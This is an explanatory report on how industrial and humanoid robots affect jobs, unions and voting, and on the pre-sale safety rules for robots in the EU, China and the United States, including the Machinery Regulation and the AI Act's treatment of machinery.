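Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, call the jobs lost to robots the displacement effect and the jobs gained through lower prices the productivity effect. In their model, the displacement effect is the same however much money a robot saves, but the productivity effect grows with the saving. A robot that costs 2% less than the workers it replaces therefore removes as many jobs as one that costs 50% less, but is worse for workers overall because it lowers prices much less.

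To measure the effects, the two economists compared commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work. Nobody had counted the robots in each zone, so they estimated each zone's exposure from its industries:

exposure = sum over all industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots added per 1,000 workers in that industry)

For example, if a fifth of a town's workers make cars, and carmakers add 100 robots per 1,000 workers while other industries add one, the town's exposure is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 1 = 20.8 robots per 1,000 workers.

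An American industry already in trouble might buy robots and also lose jobs because of that trouble, so the robots would seem to be at fault. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used robot adoption in the same industries in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting robots. They also checked that the most exposed zones had not been declining differently from other zones between 1970 and 1990, before most of the robots arrived. Other machinery and computers showed no similar harm to jobs and wages.

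Between 1990 and 2007, American firms added about one robot per thousand workers. In local areas with that much exposure to robots, the share of the population in work fell by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, compared with areas with none. That is about six jobs lost per robot. The losses included jobs in construction, shops and personal services, because people who lose work or pay spend less nearby.

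The national estimates are smaller, at 0.2 points for employment, or 3.3 jobs per robot, and 0.42% for wages, since other regions gain from cheaper goods. They are also less certain than the local ones because they depend on assumptions about how regions trade with one another. MIT Sloan, the business school of Acemoglu's university, puts the total at about 400,000 jobs lost, less than 0.3% of American employment, but the losses fell mainly on routine manual workers in places with a lot of manufacturing.

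A shock that hit the same industries in both the United States and Europe could still distort the results. Acemoglu and Restrepo tested for several such shocks, including imports from China, and concluded that they did not explain the losses.

### Germany's young workers

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to 402 German regions between 1994 and 2014. Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States, and its social security records let the researchers follow workers from job to job.

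| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1990–2007 | 1994–2014 |
| Manufacturing jobs per robot | largest losses | 1.7 lost |
| Other jobs per robot | losses in construction, retail and personal services | 2.0 gained, mostly in services to businesses |
| All local jobs per robot | about 6 lost | 0.3 gained, which is indistinguishable from zero |
| Who lost most | routine manual workers | young people who would have started in manufacturing |

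Even with the smaller of the two margins of error the researchers report, the German total could be anything from a loss of about two jobs per robot to a gain of two and a half. Some of the gain in services may also be existing jobs that were reclassified. If a car maker replaces its own cleaners with a contractor, the cleaning jobs are counted under services instead of manufacturing. Dauth and colleagues accept that automation may be connected with such outsourcing.

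Their most surprising result is that, where exposure to robots was higher, people who already worked in manufacturing in 1994 were more likely to still be at the same plant twenty years later. About three quarters of this effect came from people who had moved to a different occupation there. Their new occupations were better paid and less routine. Those who had to leave their plant typically earned less and did not easily recover.

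More than half of the fall in manufacturing jobs came from young people whom the plants never hired. Many started in services instead, and in the regions more exposed to robots, more young people went to university and fewer did apprenticeships. The researchers think it plausible that they may be better off in the long run. But because the plants never employed them, they could not negotiate with the plants or complain about losing a job.

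### Why the studies disagree

The main difference was outside the factories. In the United States, local shops and builders lost business. In Germany, robots didn't cause mass layoffs, so fewer people had to cut their spending, and manufacturers bought more services from other firms. The gains in services came from robots in the car industry. Germany exports many cars, so its carmakers don't have to rely on local buyers for their extra output.

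Unions may also affect how many jobs are lost to robots. Dauth and colleagues compared German regions with more and fewer union members. In the more unionised regions, exposure to robots led twice as many existing workers to stay at their plants, and the total fall in manufacturing jobs was about a third as large. But the margins of error overlap, and the two groups of regions may differ in other ways, so the comparison suggests that unions protect jobs but doesn't prove it.

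Results also depend on whether a study compares firms, regions or industries. Dauth and colleagues cite a study of Spanish firms that created jobs after buying robots. These firms may have taken customers from rivals without robots, and a study that looked only at the buyers would miss any jobs the rivals lost. A comparison of regions includes those losses if the rivals are nearby. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels earlier compared industries across countries and found no effect on total employment but fewer jobs for low-skilled workers.

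China installs most of the world's new robots, but the evidence on how they affect jobs there is weaker. *Effect of Industrial Robots on Employment in China* (2022) found that a 10% rise in robot density was associated with a 1.1% rise in high-tech jobs, while agriculture and mining lost jobs. Industrial robots are mostly in factories, so something else may explain much of the decline on farms and in mines.

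Job counts also don't show what happens to people who keep their jobs. *Industrial robots and worker health in China* (2026) links more robots in a region to worse health among its manufacturing workers, including slightly more chronic illness. Workers outside manufacturing reported a decline in their health almost as large as that of manufacturing workers (0.52 percentage points against 0.59), which suggests that something else in those regions caused part of the decline. But chronic illness and mental health worsened only in manufacturing, which is consistent with robots playing a part.

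These figures all describe earlier robots, mostly factory arms. Humanoids are still too few to show up in regional employment data. If robots controlled by learned models spread to warehouses, kitchens and building sites, they could take over the kind of work that displaced factory workers have moved into.

### Whether fewer jobs mean less bargaining power

Economists have less evidence about bargaining power, which is hard to measure. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025) studies the closest substitute, the share of workers who belong to a union, in 15 western European countries between 2002 and 2018. Most countries publish only a national figure, so the paper estimates regional ones. It uses a large survey to estimate how likely people were to be union members, given their age, sex, education, occupation, industry and region, and then census data to count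 how many people of each type lived in each region.

Union membership fell more in regions with greater exposure to robots. A difference of one standard deviation in exposure went with a fall in membership of about a third of a standard deviation. This happened because jobs shifted between industries. Suppose a town has 4,000 factory workers, half of them in a union, and 6,000 service workers, a tenth of them in a union. Members make up 26% of the workforce. If 1,000 jobs move from factories to services, their share falls to 22%, even though the membership rate in each industry stays the same. Agnolin and colleagues found no clear evidence that workers inside the most automated industries left their unions.

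This supports the second step of the argument, but robots can't be the main reason for the long decline of unions. The researchers themselves say the decline became marked in the 1980s, while the number of robots began to grow rapidly in the mid-1990s. Among men in the American private sector, union membership fell from 34% in 1973 to 8% in 2007. American firms added only about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007.

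Union membership is also an imperfect measure of power, because in many countries union agreements cover people who are not members, and a small group can have more power than a large one. If a container terminal replaces 500 dockworkers with robots and 50 technicians, the 50 can stop it as completely as the 500 could, and their union needs a tenth of the money to support them during a strike. But they have this power only if the employer can't easily find other technicians, and it doesn't help the 450 workers who have left.

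Unions also represent workers in politics. They encourage people to vote, train some of them for public office and press parties to deal with pay and social insurance. Agnolin and colleagues cite research in the United States that links weaker unions to lower turnout and fewer legislators from working-class backgrounds.

### Robots and the radical right

Workers who have lost their union still have a vote. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied how Europeans more exposed to robots used theirs between the late 1990s and 2016. The study's measure of exposure combines three things:

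- the occupations a person with given characteristics would probably have had in that region before robots spread;
- how easily machines can do the work in those occupations;
- how fast the country was adopting robots in that year.

A person's current job would be a poor measure of their exposure to robots, because someone who lost factory work to a robot and now drives a van would be counted as unexposed.

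According to Bocconi University, where the three researchers work, a person more exposed to robots than 75% of people is 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than a person more exposed than only 25%. These parties averaged about 5% in the sample, so if the two people's likelihoods are equally far above and below that average, the more exposed person is about twice as likely to vote this way. In northern France in 2002, where exposure was very unequal, the gap reached 6.5 points. More exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with their government and with democracy.

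The result remained when Anelli and colleagues controlled for hostility to immigration, fear of losing status, traditional values and globalisation. They predicted exposure from people's characteristics and where they live, and did not observe whether a robot affected anyone's job. Highly exposed people may also differ from others in ways the statistical controls miss. The researchers say in PsyPost, a psychology news site, that they have documented one cause among many, so the study does not show that robots created the radical right.

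According to IFOW, the radical right gains voters mainly among people who feel at risk of moving down in society, while people in actual hardship become more apathetic about politics. If so, workers who expect a robot to take their jobs may change their vote, while those who have already lost their jobs may stop voting. IFOW adds that it is difficult to measure how much at risk people feel.

Piero Stanig suspected that economic distress had turned people to the right partly because unions had declined. To test this, his team collected regional union membership figures, which it published in 2025. The figures support the idea that robots weaken unions, but don't establish that weaker unions send voters to the right.

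The voting study only partly fits the last step of the argument. Its finding of lower satisfaction with democracy is what we would expect if workers felt ignored. But politicians have a reason to compete for a group whose votes respond to robots, so these workers have not lost their influence. Whether they gain a say over the machines depends on what the parties they support do in office.

### What the Luddites wanted

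English textile workers in the early nineteenth century had no secure unions, and most could not vote. Parliament had banned workers from joining together to raise their wages. The Luddite movement began in Nottingham in March 1811 and spread through the Midlands, Lancashire and Yorkshire over the next two years. Its members took their name from Ned Ludd, a legendary weaver said to have smashed two knitting frames.

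Many Luddites operated machines themselves. In the Midlands, they broke the "wide" frames that some employers used to make cheap, inferior goods, and left other frames alone. They justified their demands through the Company of Framework Knitters, a recognised body that already negotiated with employers. In their letters, Luddites in the north-west more often asked for laws such as a minimum wage. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot", because workers scattered over many small workshops could hardly organise a strike.

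This description fits the Midlands best. The croppers of Yorkshire, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth, faced mass unemployment from machines that did the same work, and weavers in the north-west wanted to get rid of steam looms. For these workers, the machine itself was much of the problem, since few conditions on its use would have preserved their trades.

The government deployed about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites and in 1812 made machine-breaking punishable by death. It tried more than 60 men at York, many of whom had nothing to do with the movement, and executed or transported some of those it convicted. The revolt gave the workers no lasting say. Today "Luddite" usually means someone who dislikes new technology, but many of the Luddites were arguing about pay and quality.

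### Works councils

German workers now have a legal way to raise such questions before a machine arrives. In any workplace with at least five permanent employees, the staff can elect a works council, which represents them to the employer and is formally separate from the union. The employer must inform the council about planned machinery and working methods and discuss their effects with it. The employer also needs the council's consent to introduce equipment that can monitor how employees behave or perform, and a conciliation board decides if the two sides can't agree. In firms with more than 20 employees entitled to vote, the council can also demand compensation for staff harmed by a major change.

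A works council can't simply forbid a robot. If a company wants to replace its bottle packers with a robot arm, the council can negotiate retraining, transfers and severance pay. It has more power over warehouse software that records how fast each person picks items, because the software monitors workers. The council could agree to it on condition that managers see only team averages, or that nobody is disciplined for a slow day.

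Dauth and colleagues mention works councils as one way strong regions protect incumbents, since councils take part in decisions about how firms organise work and can make concessions to prevent mass layoffs. But their data cover union membership, not councils, so the study can't show how much councils contribute. Many small workplaces have no council, because the law lets employees elect one but doesn't require them to.

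### Dockworkers and car workers

American dockworkers won their terms by striking. In October 2024, the International Longshoremen's Association closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. The two sides soon agreed on a pay rise of about 62% over six years, but disagreement over automation delayed the rest of the contract until January 2025. The contract continues a ban on terminals and equipment that operate without human involvement. Employers may bring in semi-automated cranes if they also meet staffing guarantees. This gives the union a say over the machines until the contract expires in 2030, but it may keep the ports from becoming more efficient.

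The West Coast dockworkers' union made a different bargain in 1960. It let employers introduce machinery in return for what was in effect a share of the savings, a fund that protected the pay of registered dockworkers and helped older ones retire early. A ban preserves jobs for future dockworkers while it lasts, but such a fund mainly protects current ones. German plants similarly kept their existing workers and hired fewer young people.

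Hyundai controls Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid robot Atlas, and in January 2026 it presented plans to use Atlas in its factories. Before any humanoids arrived, the Hyundai Motor union in South Korea responded that not a single robot would enter the workplace without an agreement between labour and management. The union didn't reject robots altogether, and South Korea already has the highest density of industrial robots in the world. But it demanded a veto, which is more power than a German works council has.

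Hyundai planned to use Atlas robots from 2028, first at its factory in the US state of Georgia, where the Korean union has no vote. Even if the union wins its veto in Korea, Hyundai could expand in places where the veto doesn't apply, and knowing this may lead the union to settle for less.

### Taxing robots

A robot tax would charge employers for automating, whether or not their workers have a union. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates popularised the idea in 2017. He argued that a worker's wages bring in income tax and social insurance contributions, so a robot that does the same work should bring in a similar amount.

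One economic argument is that existing taxes can lead firms to replace workers with robots that cost more before tax. Suppose a worker costs a firm €50,000 a year, including €15,000 in tax, and a robot that does the same job costs €45,000 a year, with no tax. The firm saves €5,000 a year by installing the robot, but only because the state taxes the worker more. The worker would have done the job for €35,000 after tax, and the state loses €15,000 a year unless he finds another job. A tax of a little over €5,000 a year on the robot would remove the firm's reason to switch, but so would an equal cut in the tax on the worker's wages.

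Economists also defend a robot tax as a way to help people who can't easily change occupation. The tax slows the fall in demand for their work, and the government doesn't have to identify them individually. Economists usually advise keeping it low, because every useful robot that a firm doesn't install makes the country a little poorer. It should also be temporary. Young people can choose other careers, as they did in the exposed German regions, so the tax loses its purpose once the affected generation has retired.

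A low tax on robots would raise little money. If each of the 60,500 industrial robots that EU firms installed in 2025 had cost €50,000, a 10% tax would have raised about €300 million, or less than €1 for each EU resident. The case for the tax therefore depends on slowing automation, not on raising revenue.

Robots are hard to define for tax purposes. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that the industry's definition excludes textile looms, cranes and lifts because they have a single purpose or need an operator. If a tax law used this definition, a maker could avoid the tax by locking a robot arm to a single task, and a humanoid operated remotely might not count as a robot. Software that replaces a clerk would also go untaxed.

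Deciding what to tax is a separate problem. About two thirds of the cost of a robot goes to local specialists who install, program and maintain it, so a 10% tax on the machine alone would add €5,000 to a €150,000 project, or little more than 3%. If the tax also covered these services, firms would have a reason to describe them as something else. A tax per lost job would come closest to Gates's idea, but inspectors cannot count the young people a plant would have hired without the robots.

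Governments have been reluctant to tax robots, and no national government is known to have introduced a tax on robots as such. The European Parliament rejected the idea in 2017 when it called for EU rules on robots. In the same year, South Korea reduced a tax break for firms that invest in automation. Newspapers called this the world's first robot tax, although it only made a subsidy smaller.

### The employers' case

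Employers argue that if one country slows down automation, production will move to another. Suppose robots would eliminate 200 of a factory's 1,000 jobs, but without them the factory might become too expensive to run and close. If the risk of closure is above 20%, refusing the robots would eliminate more jobs on average than accepting them.

The history of Europe's industrial regions gives this argument some support. In Bocconi University's summary, Italo Colantone says that imports from emerging economies led to the decline of entire industrial districts, while firms that adopt robots tend to be successful and can in principle generate money for redistribution. Robots could also bring production back from abroad. According to Inkstick Media (2022), Colantone and his colleagues think this may create jobs, though mainly for people whose skills complement the robots.

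The threat to move is stronger in some industries than others. A car maker can build its next model in another country, but a care home can't move its residents abroad, and a port can lose only the cargo that ships can land elsewhere. Employers also have an interest in exaggerating the risk that work will move, and staff can't tell how large it is without seeing the accounts. In larger German firms, the employer has to discuss the company's finances with a committee appointed by the works council. This lets employees challenge the employer's estimate of the risk, but not a decision to close a plant.

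### Robots where workers are scarce

Robots may fill jobs in ageing societies that have too few workers. Perlo and colleagues expect that future robots could do essential work in farming and manufacturing as the working-age population shrinks. If 1,000 workers in a town retire and only 800 young people replace them, robots could do the work of the other 200 without anyone having to lose a job.

Ageing partly explains where robots are used. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the faster adoption of robots in several European countries largely to their populations ageing faster than the American one. Automation may also age the workforce. In Germany it raised the average age of workers in the exposed regions, because young people started work elsewhere. A factory that hires few young people for twenty years will eventually run short of experienced workers, and may then give that shortage as a reason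 to buy more robots.

The argument that robots fill labour shortages is weaker in care for the elderly, where people most often make it. Hardly anyone buys robots for care at home, while car makers, who can pay well, have long been the biggest buyers of industrial robots. A shortage can also mean that the pay is too low. A care home that can't fill its night shifts at €25 an hour might fill them at €32, and its managers may prefer a robot to paying the higher wage.

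A labour shortage is also one of the few advantages that badly organised workers have. Carers without a union can still leave for a better employer, and the care home has to take their complaints seriously while replacements are hard to find. A robot that relieves the shortage reduces that pressure, even if it does only the lifting that the carers were glad to give up. Carers can therefore negotiate better over staffing, pace and monitoring before the home buys the robot than afterwards.

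## Rules a machine must meet before it is sold

Carers who negotiate over a new robot can influence how the home uses it, but usually not how the maker builds it, because the maker has already decided how fast it moves, how it stops and who can reach it over the internet. Rules that apply before sale can affect those decisions. The European Union has the most detailed rules, China has begun to write its own for humanoids, and the United States leaves most of this to employers, customers and the courts.

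The main EU law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, usually called the Machinery Regulation. On 20 January 2027 it replaces a directive from 2006. It applies to machines of any shape, so a humanoid factory robot comes under the same law as a conveyor belt.

### How a warehouse cart gets its CE mark

Conformity assessment is a check, done before sale by the maker or an outside body, that a product meets the legal safety requirements. Suppose a company wants to sell a mobile robot in the EU. The robot is a low cart that carries shelves around a warehouse, weighs 200 kilograms when loaded, and can drive at 2 metres a second.

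The company starts with a risk assessment. It writes down what the cart is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it, such as by riding on it. Then it estimates how likely each situation is to hurt someone, and how badly. It must design out dangers where it can, add protective devices against those that remain, and rely on warnings only for the rest. The loaded cart carries 400 joules of energy at 2 metres a second but only 25 at half a metre a second, so a low speed limit in aisles where people walk removes much of the danger before any sensors are added. The company can't use a sticker telling people to keep clear instead. The risk assessment is much harder for a humanoid that does whatever its owner asks, because its possible uses can't all be listed.

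Next, the company compares the design with the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III to the Regulation. These mostly describe results, such as that a machine must not start unexpectedly, and let the maker choose how to achieve them. If the company follows a harmonised standard, its product is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. Harmonised standards are European technical standards whose references the EU has published for this purpose. The company can choose not to follow them, but then it has to show in some other way that the cart is safe.

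The company must keep the technical documentation for at least ten years. Authorities can demand the cart's source code if they need it to check compliance. The Regulation defines source code as software written so that it is "unambiguous and understandable to humans", which describes a fixed program well but not the many numbers inside a learned model.

If the cart passes the assessment, the company signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on it. On most machines, the mark is the maker's own statement that the product meets the law, although it looks like an official seal.

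An importer who brings in a cart from China must make sure that the maker has done all this, and must put its own name and address on the product. A company that builds robots only for its own factories also counts as a manufacturer, so the assessment applies to a carmaker's humanoids even if the company never sells them. The Regulation exempts machines built for temporary use in research laboratories.

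### When the maker may check its own work

For most machinery, the maker carries out the whole assessment. Annex I to the Regulation lists the exceptions in two parts. Makers of Part B products, such as devices that detect the presence of people, can assess these products themselves only if they follow a harmonised standard that covers all the relevant requirements. Part A products must always be assessed by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has approved for the task. Part A has six categories, according to a European Parliament summary, including safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". The notified body can examine a specimen of the product, approve the maker's whole quality system, or verify a single unit, according to the list of annexes published by EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work.

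The cart itself is not on the list. If it uses an ordinary laser scanner to stop for people, the company can do the assessment alone, even if a learned model plans the cart's routes. If a learned model recognises people and triggers the stop, the outside body may have to examine that system, but not the wheels or the battery.

Whether the rule applies is uncertain because nobody has settled what "self-evolving" means. Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the Regulation contains no technical definition of the term, and says it covers much more than many technologists would assume. A narrow reading covers only models that keep learning after the sale, while a broad one also includes models that learned their behaviour from data and then stopped changing. Intertek earns money from testing, so it benefits from the broad reading.

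There is still a good argument for the broad reading. The robot arm that learned to stop for orange vests instead of people would be dangerous on its first day, even if it learned nothing further, and under the narrow reading its maker could be the only one to check it. But under the broad reading, a maker facing an expensive outside assessment might leave out a learned person detector that would have made the cart safer, or keep it as a convenience feature and rely on the scanner to meet the legal safety requirements. The second choice is harmless only if the scanner is good enough without the detector.

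Part A has no separate category for humanoids. The Commission, the EU's executive, can add a category of machines that presents a serious potential risk. Grounds for doing so include missing standards and uncertainty in the existing methods of risk assessment for a new technology. Both arguably apply to machines that balance on two legs. But the Commission also has to consider accident data from at least the preceding four years, and few humanoids have been at work that long. Member states had to report such data by July 2025 and then every five years, so the next regular report is due in 2030. A government can raise a concern before then, and the Commission has to assess it immediately.

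### What the EU requires of autonomous machines

An autonomous cart can have a supervisor who follows its work remotely. The cart must send the supervisor information and alerts, and the supervisor can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position, according to *The new machinery regulation is published* by CEMA, which represents Europe's makers of farm machinery. The supervisor can't steer it, which limits the harm that a mistaken supervisor or an intruder could do.

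The cart also has to travel safely within a defined working area, kept there by physical borders or obstacle detection. The Regulation doesn't limit how many carts one person can supervise, which leaves staffing to the employer.

If a machine's behaviour can change, the risk assessment must cover how it will behave later as well as on the day of sale. Annex III also requires that learning not take the machine beyond its defined task and permitted area, that the machine record data about its safety-related decisions, and that people be able to correct it at any time. A cart could thus learn a quicker way round a pillar, but not a shortcut through a car park outside its permitted area.

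The requirements on tampering apply to both learned and fixed programs. Connecting another device to the cart must not create a hazard, and the maker must protect safety software against accidental or deliberate corruption. The cart must also collect evidence of interventions in that software, which partly serves as an access log. These requirements do not prevent the maker from changing the cart through an update.

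Updates are hard to cover with any check made before sale. Under the Regulation, a "substantial modification" is a physical or digital change that the maker did not foresee, that creates or increases a risk, and that makes certain new protective measures necessary. Anyone who makes such a change has to assess the machine again. An update that the maker planned from the start doesn't meet the definition. Read literally, the definition also excludes an unplanned update that makes the cart worse at recognising children, if restoring the old software would solve the problem without any new guard. The maker would still have to correct the cart, but only once it had reason to believe that the cart no longer met the requirements.

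Repeating the assessment after every update would take a lot of testing. As a statistical rule of thumb, if a system has run for *n* hours without a dangerous failure, one can be about 95% confident that it has fewer than 3/*n* dangerous failures an hour. The company would therefore need three million hours without a dangerous failure to show by testing alone that a learned person detector has less than one in a million hours, the level required for the riskiest functions of industrial robots. With 100 carts running day and night, that takes about three years and five months. If the company retrained the model every month, it would have to restart the count each time.

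Makers can shorten the testing by using simulation, provided the simulated warehouse contains the situations that matter. They can also have a simple, unchanging scanner control stopping and leave everything else to the learned model. The European rules make the second option easier, since the company then doesn't have to involve an outside body or do the calculations.

### How machinery moved within the AI Act

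The EU's 2024 AI Act imposes duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as choosing job applicants, and others because they are part of a dangerous product. Annex I to the Act lists the laws on such products in two sections. The duties apply directly to products under Section A. For products under Section B, such as aircraft, the duties must first be added to the product's own law.

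The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B on 27 July 2026. For AI that is high-risk because it belongs to a machine, little of the Act now applies directly beyond the test of what counts as high-risk, a provision on real-world testing and the closing articles. The Commission must therefore add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under an existing law and which Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

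The amendment lists the duties that the delegated acts must reflect, including risk management, the quality of training data, documentation, human oversight, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. For human oversight, the AI Act requires providers to design the system so that a person can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, and override or stop it. The Act also mentions automation bias, the tendency of supervisors to rely too much on a machine's output.

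Until the delegated acts apply, the old directive covers new machines up to 19 January 2027, and the Machinery Regulation, including its limits on how their behaviour may change, covers them afterwards. Manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act, and their AI is then presumed to meet the new machinery requirements. Those standards are late, which limits how much this helps, and their delay was one reason for postponing the Act's high-risk duties.

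### Which machines fall outside

The Machinery Regulation excludes "household appliances intended for domestic use", insofar as EU laws on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. A robot vacuum cleaner is clearly such an appliance, and its maker normally checks it under those laws without an outside assessor. The status of a home humanoid is less clear, because the Regulation doesn't define a household appliance. Its maker could argue that a robot that loads the dishwasher is a household appliance, just as the dishwasher is. An authority could reply that a humanoid, unlike a dishwasher, walks around the home and could fall on a child.

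The Regulation also excludes cars, which have their own law, and machines designed for military or police purposes. The European rules on supervision and changing behaviour therefore don't cover military and police robots, for which the argument about machines that can't refuse orders is strongest.

Far fewer machines come under the high-risk duties than under the Regulation. In the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), written because EU machinery law applies in Northern Ireland, the UK government gives two conditions, both of which a machine must meet:

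1. The AI is a safety component, meaning that its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or that its failure could endanger them.
2. The machine is of a type that needs an outside assessment under the Machinery Regulation, even if the maker can avoid the assessment by following harmonised standards.

AI that only serves convenience, efficiency or automation does not count as having a safety function. Based on talks with industry, the department concludes that relatively few machines currently meet both conditions. It expects the number to grow and describes the requirements as futureproofing. The talks are weak evidence, because the companies have an interest in the answer and the memorandum gives no count, but the conditions make the conclusion plausible.

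In a factory humanoid, a learned model might control every movement while a separate conventional circuit handles the stop button. The model could meet the first condition, because a failure that drops a crate on someone endangers a person. But the second condition depends on Annex I, where the machine-learning entries concern systems that perform safety functions. The humanoid would probably not qualify, so the high-risk duties would not apply to the model that controls its movements.

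### One assessment or a gap

The argument for the change is that makers should not have to prove the same thing twice. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that deals with occupational risks in Europe, gives the example of a company whose AI system detects people. Under Section A, the company might have had to assess the AI component under the AI Act and then the whole machine, including that component, under machinery law. Under Section B, one assessment is enough. The UK department similarly expects one set of tests and documents instead of two, and thinks the Commission can adapt the AI duties to the way machinery makers work.

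The saving is probably smaller than that suggests. The AI Act already allowed companies to meet its risk and quality management requirements through their existing systems, as the amendment's preamble states. Few machines qualify, so few makers would have paid twice.

Critics of such a change fear a gap in regulation. Moving machinery out of Section A creates no gap before August 2028, because the same amendment postponed the high-risk duties for all AI in products by a year, from August 2027 to that date. The cart's maker would have had no AI Act duties before then even if machinery had stayed in Section A.

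A gap could open afterwards, because the machinery provisions contain no fallback if the Commission misses its deadline. The AI Act's duties would not return. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend that by another two. The Commission would therefore have to adopt the rules by about the beginning of April 2028, and makers would want to see them much earlier. If the rules came late, the cart would still have to stay within its task and remain correctable, but machinery law would not require anyone to use representative training data, which would have helped with the orange vests.

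EUROGIP stresses that the effect depends on delegated acts whose content isn't known yet. The Commission must ensure that the "relevant" requirements are reflected, and it could interpret that word broadly or narrowly.

Even if the Commission carries over every AI Act duty it must into the rules for machines, the duties on those who use high-risk systems will be lost. The AI Act requires them to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to exercise it, and requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. The delegated acts do not have to include these duties, and Annex III of the Machinery Regulation covers how makers design machines, not how employers use them. The maker of a warehouse cart will therefore have to make oversight possible, but the warehouse's duty to staff that oversight properly will have to come from general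 workplace law. Member states can add rules to protect workers who use machines, as long as these don't require changes to a machine that complies with the Regulation. Software that monitors and rates workers is high-risk on other grounds and keeps the AI Act's duties, which begin for such systems in December 2027.

Few machines qualify today, so both the saving and the loss are small. They will matter more if learned models take over safety functions in ordinary robots, which is the development the high-risk duties were written for.

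### China's standards for humanoids

China is writing rules specifically for humanoid robots and embodied AI. On 28 February 2026 a technical committee under the industry ministry released a standard system for them, which TechNode's *China releases first national standard framework for humanoid robots and embodied AI* (2026) describes as the first at national level. According to Huanqiu's *我国首个国家级人形机器人与具身智能标准体系发布* (2026), it has six parts: common foundations, brain-like and intelligent computing, limbs and components, whole machines and systems, applications, and safety and ethics. The system is a plan of which standards the country needs, so it doesn't set requirements a company could comply with, such as a limit on gripping force. In August the ministry proposed writing at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for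 humanoid robots* (2026).

On 2 December 2026 the ministry went further and announced nine mandatory standards. Mandatory national standards in China have the force of law, and companies may not make, sell or import products that fail them. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) lists the subjects as ethics, electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording and the management of whole machines.

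The ethics standard is still only a plan, although press reports often call it a draft. From 3 to 9 December, the ministry asked for comments on the plan to write it. unwire.hk's *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準 限制過度情感陪伴* (2026) also reports that the standard is neither final nor in force. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) gives the drafting period as 18 months, so the text might be ready around the middle of 2028.

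The planned contents, as 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, reported them for the state news agency Xinhua, include these requirements:

- Each robot has a unique identity number that nobody can alter.
- The robot keeps reminding people that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on.
- The user has to confirm intimate physical contact actively.
- One press or click turns off the robot's emotional mode.
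- The robot must not induce users to become emotionally dependent, and makers must limit "excessive" emotional companionship.

The identity number is the most practical of these requirements, since it could connect a robot that hurt someone with the company responsible for it. Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) describes a platform, opened in June, that already gives each humanoid an identity from development to recycling. Investigators would still need an access log to find out who was controlling the robot at the time of the injury.

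Requiring a robot to constantly disclose that it is a robot may be useful now that some makers are giving humanoids hair and skin, though it seems superfluous for a machine with a metal face. The disclosure could also mislead when an employee in a distant office is driving the robot, because it leaves out the person watching through the robot's cameras. A rule for homes would have to require disclosure of the remote operator too, and none of the reported terms does.

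The rule requiring consent to intimate contact is hardest to apply in care, one of the uses the ministry has in mind. Someone with dementia may be unable to confirm that a robot can wash him, and if his daughter confirms it for him, the user has not consented. "Excessive" companionship also needs a definition that a tester can apply. A limit on hours of conversation would be easy to measure, but it would restrict a widow whose only daily conversation is with a robot, while allowing a robot to flatter a teenager for twenty minutes.

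UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot, three of China's humanoid makers, are helping to write the standard. They know what the machines can do better than the officials do, but they gain from rules their own products already meet. Unitree's robots had built-in access that strangers could exploit, so the separate standard on cryptography will be a better test of the ministry's independence from the companies than the one on emotions.

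### What the United States requires

No American agency has to approve the safety of an ordinary robot before its maker sells it, so a company can sell the warehouse cart in Ohio without any equivalent of the CE mark. The Food and Drug Administration does review many medical robots before sale. Makers of children's products must have an outside laboratory test the products against safety rules, but those rules cover hazards such as lead and small parts, not how a toy robot's software behaves.

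At work, safety law applies to the employer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specific to robots. It relies on general rules, such as those on guarding moving parts and cutting the power during repairs, and on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to kill or seriously injure. An employer who buys a badly designed cart can therefore be in breach even if the company that designed it isn't. Large customers respond by requiring carts to meet the voluntary standard R15.08 before they order them, but small firms buying second-hand carts are less likely to do so.

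The Consumer Product Safety Commission can issue mandatory standards for household machines, but the law requires it to rely on a voluntary standard if that standard would deal with the risk and most of the industry follows it. This works tolerably well for mature products. For humanoid robots in the home, the relevant voluntary standards are unfinished or don't address balancing, and the Commission's other powers mostly apply once a product is on sale.

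Most connected robots need approval from the Federal Communications Commission before sale, and the commission no longer approves new foreign-made models. The approval process doesn't test whether a robot moves safely.

Robot bills in the US Congress elected in 2024 have dealt mainly with Chinese suppliers and national strategy, not with safety before sale. Any that haven't passed when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Some states have tried to regulate how employers use automated systems. In 2025 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have restricted employers' reliance on software when disciplining or dismissing workers. The bill would have given workers some protection from warehouse software, but it set no requirements for machines.

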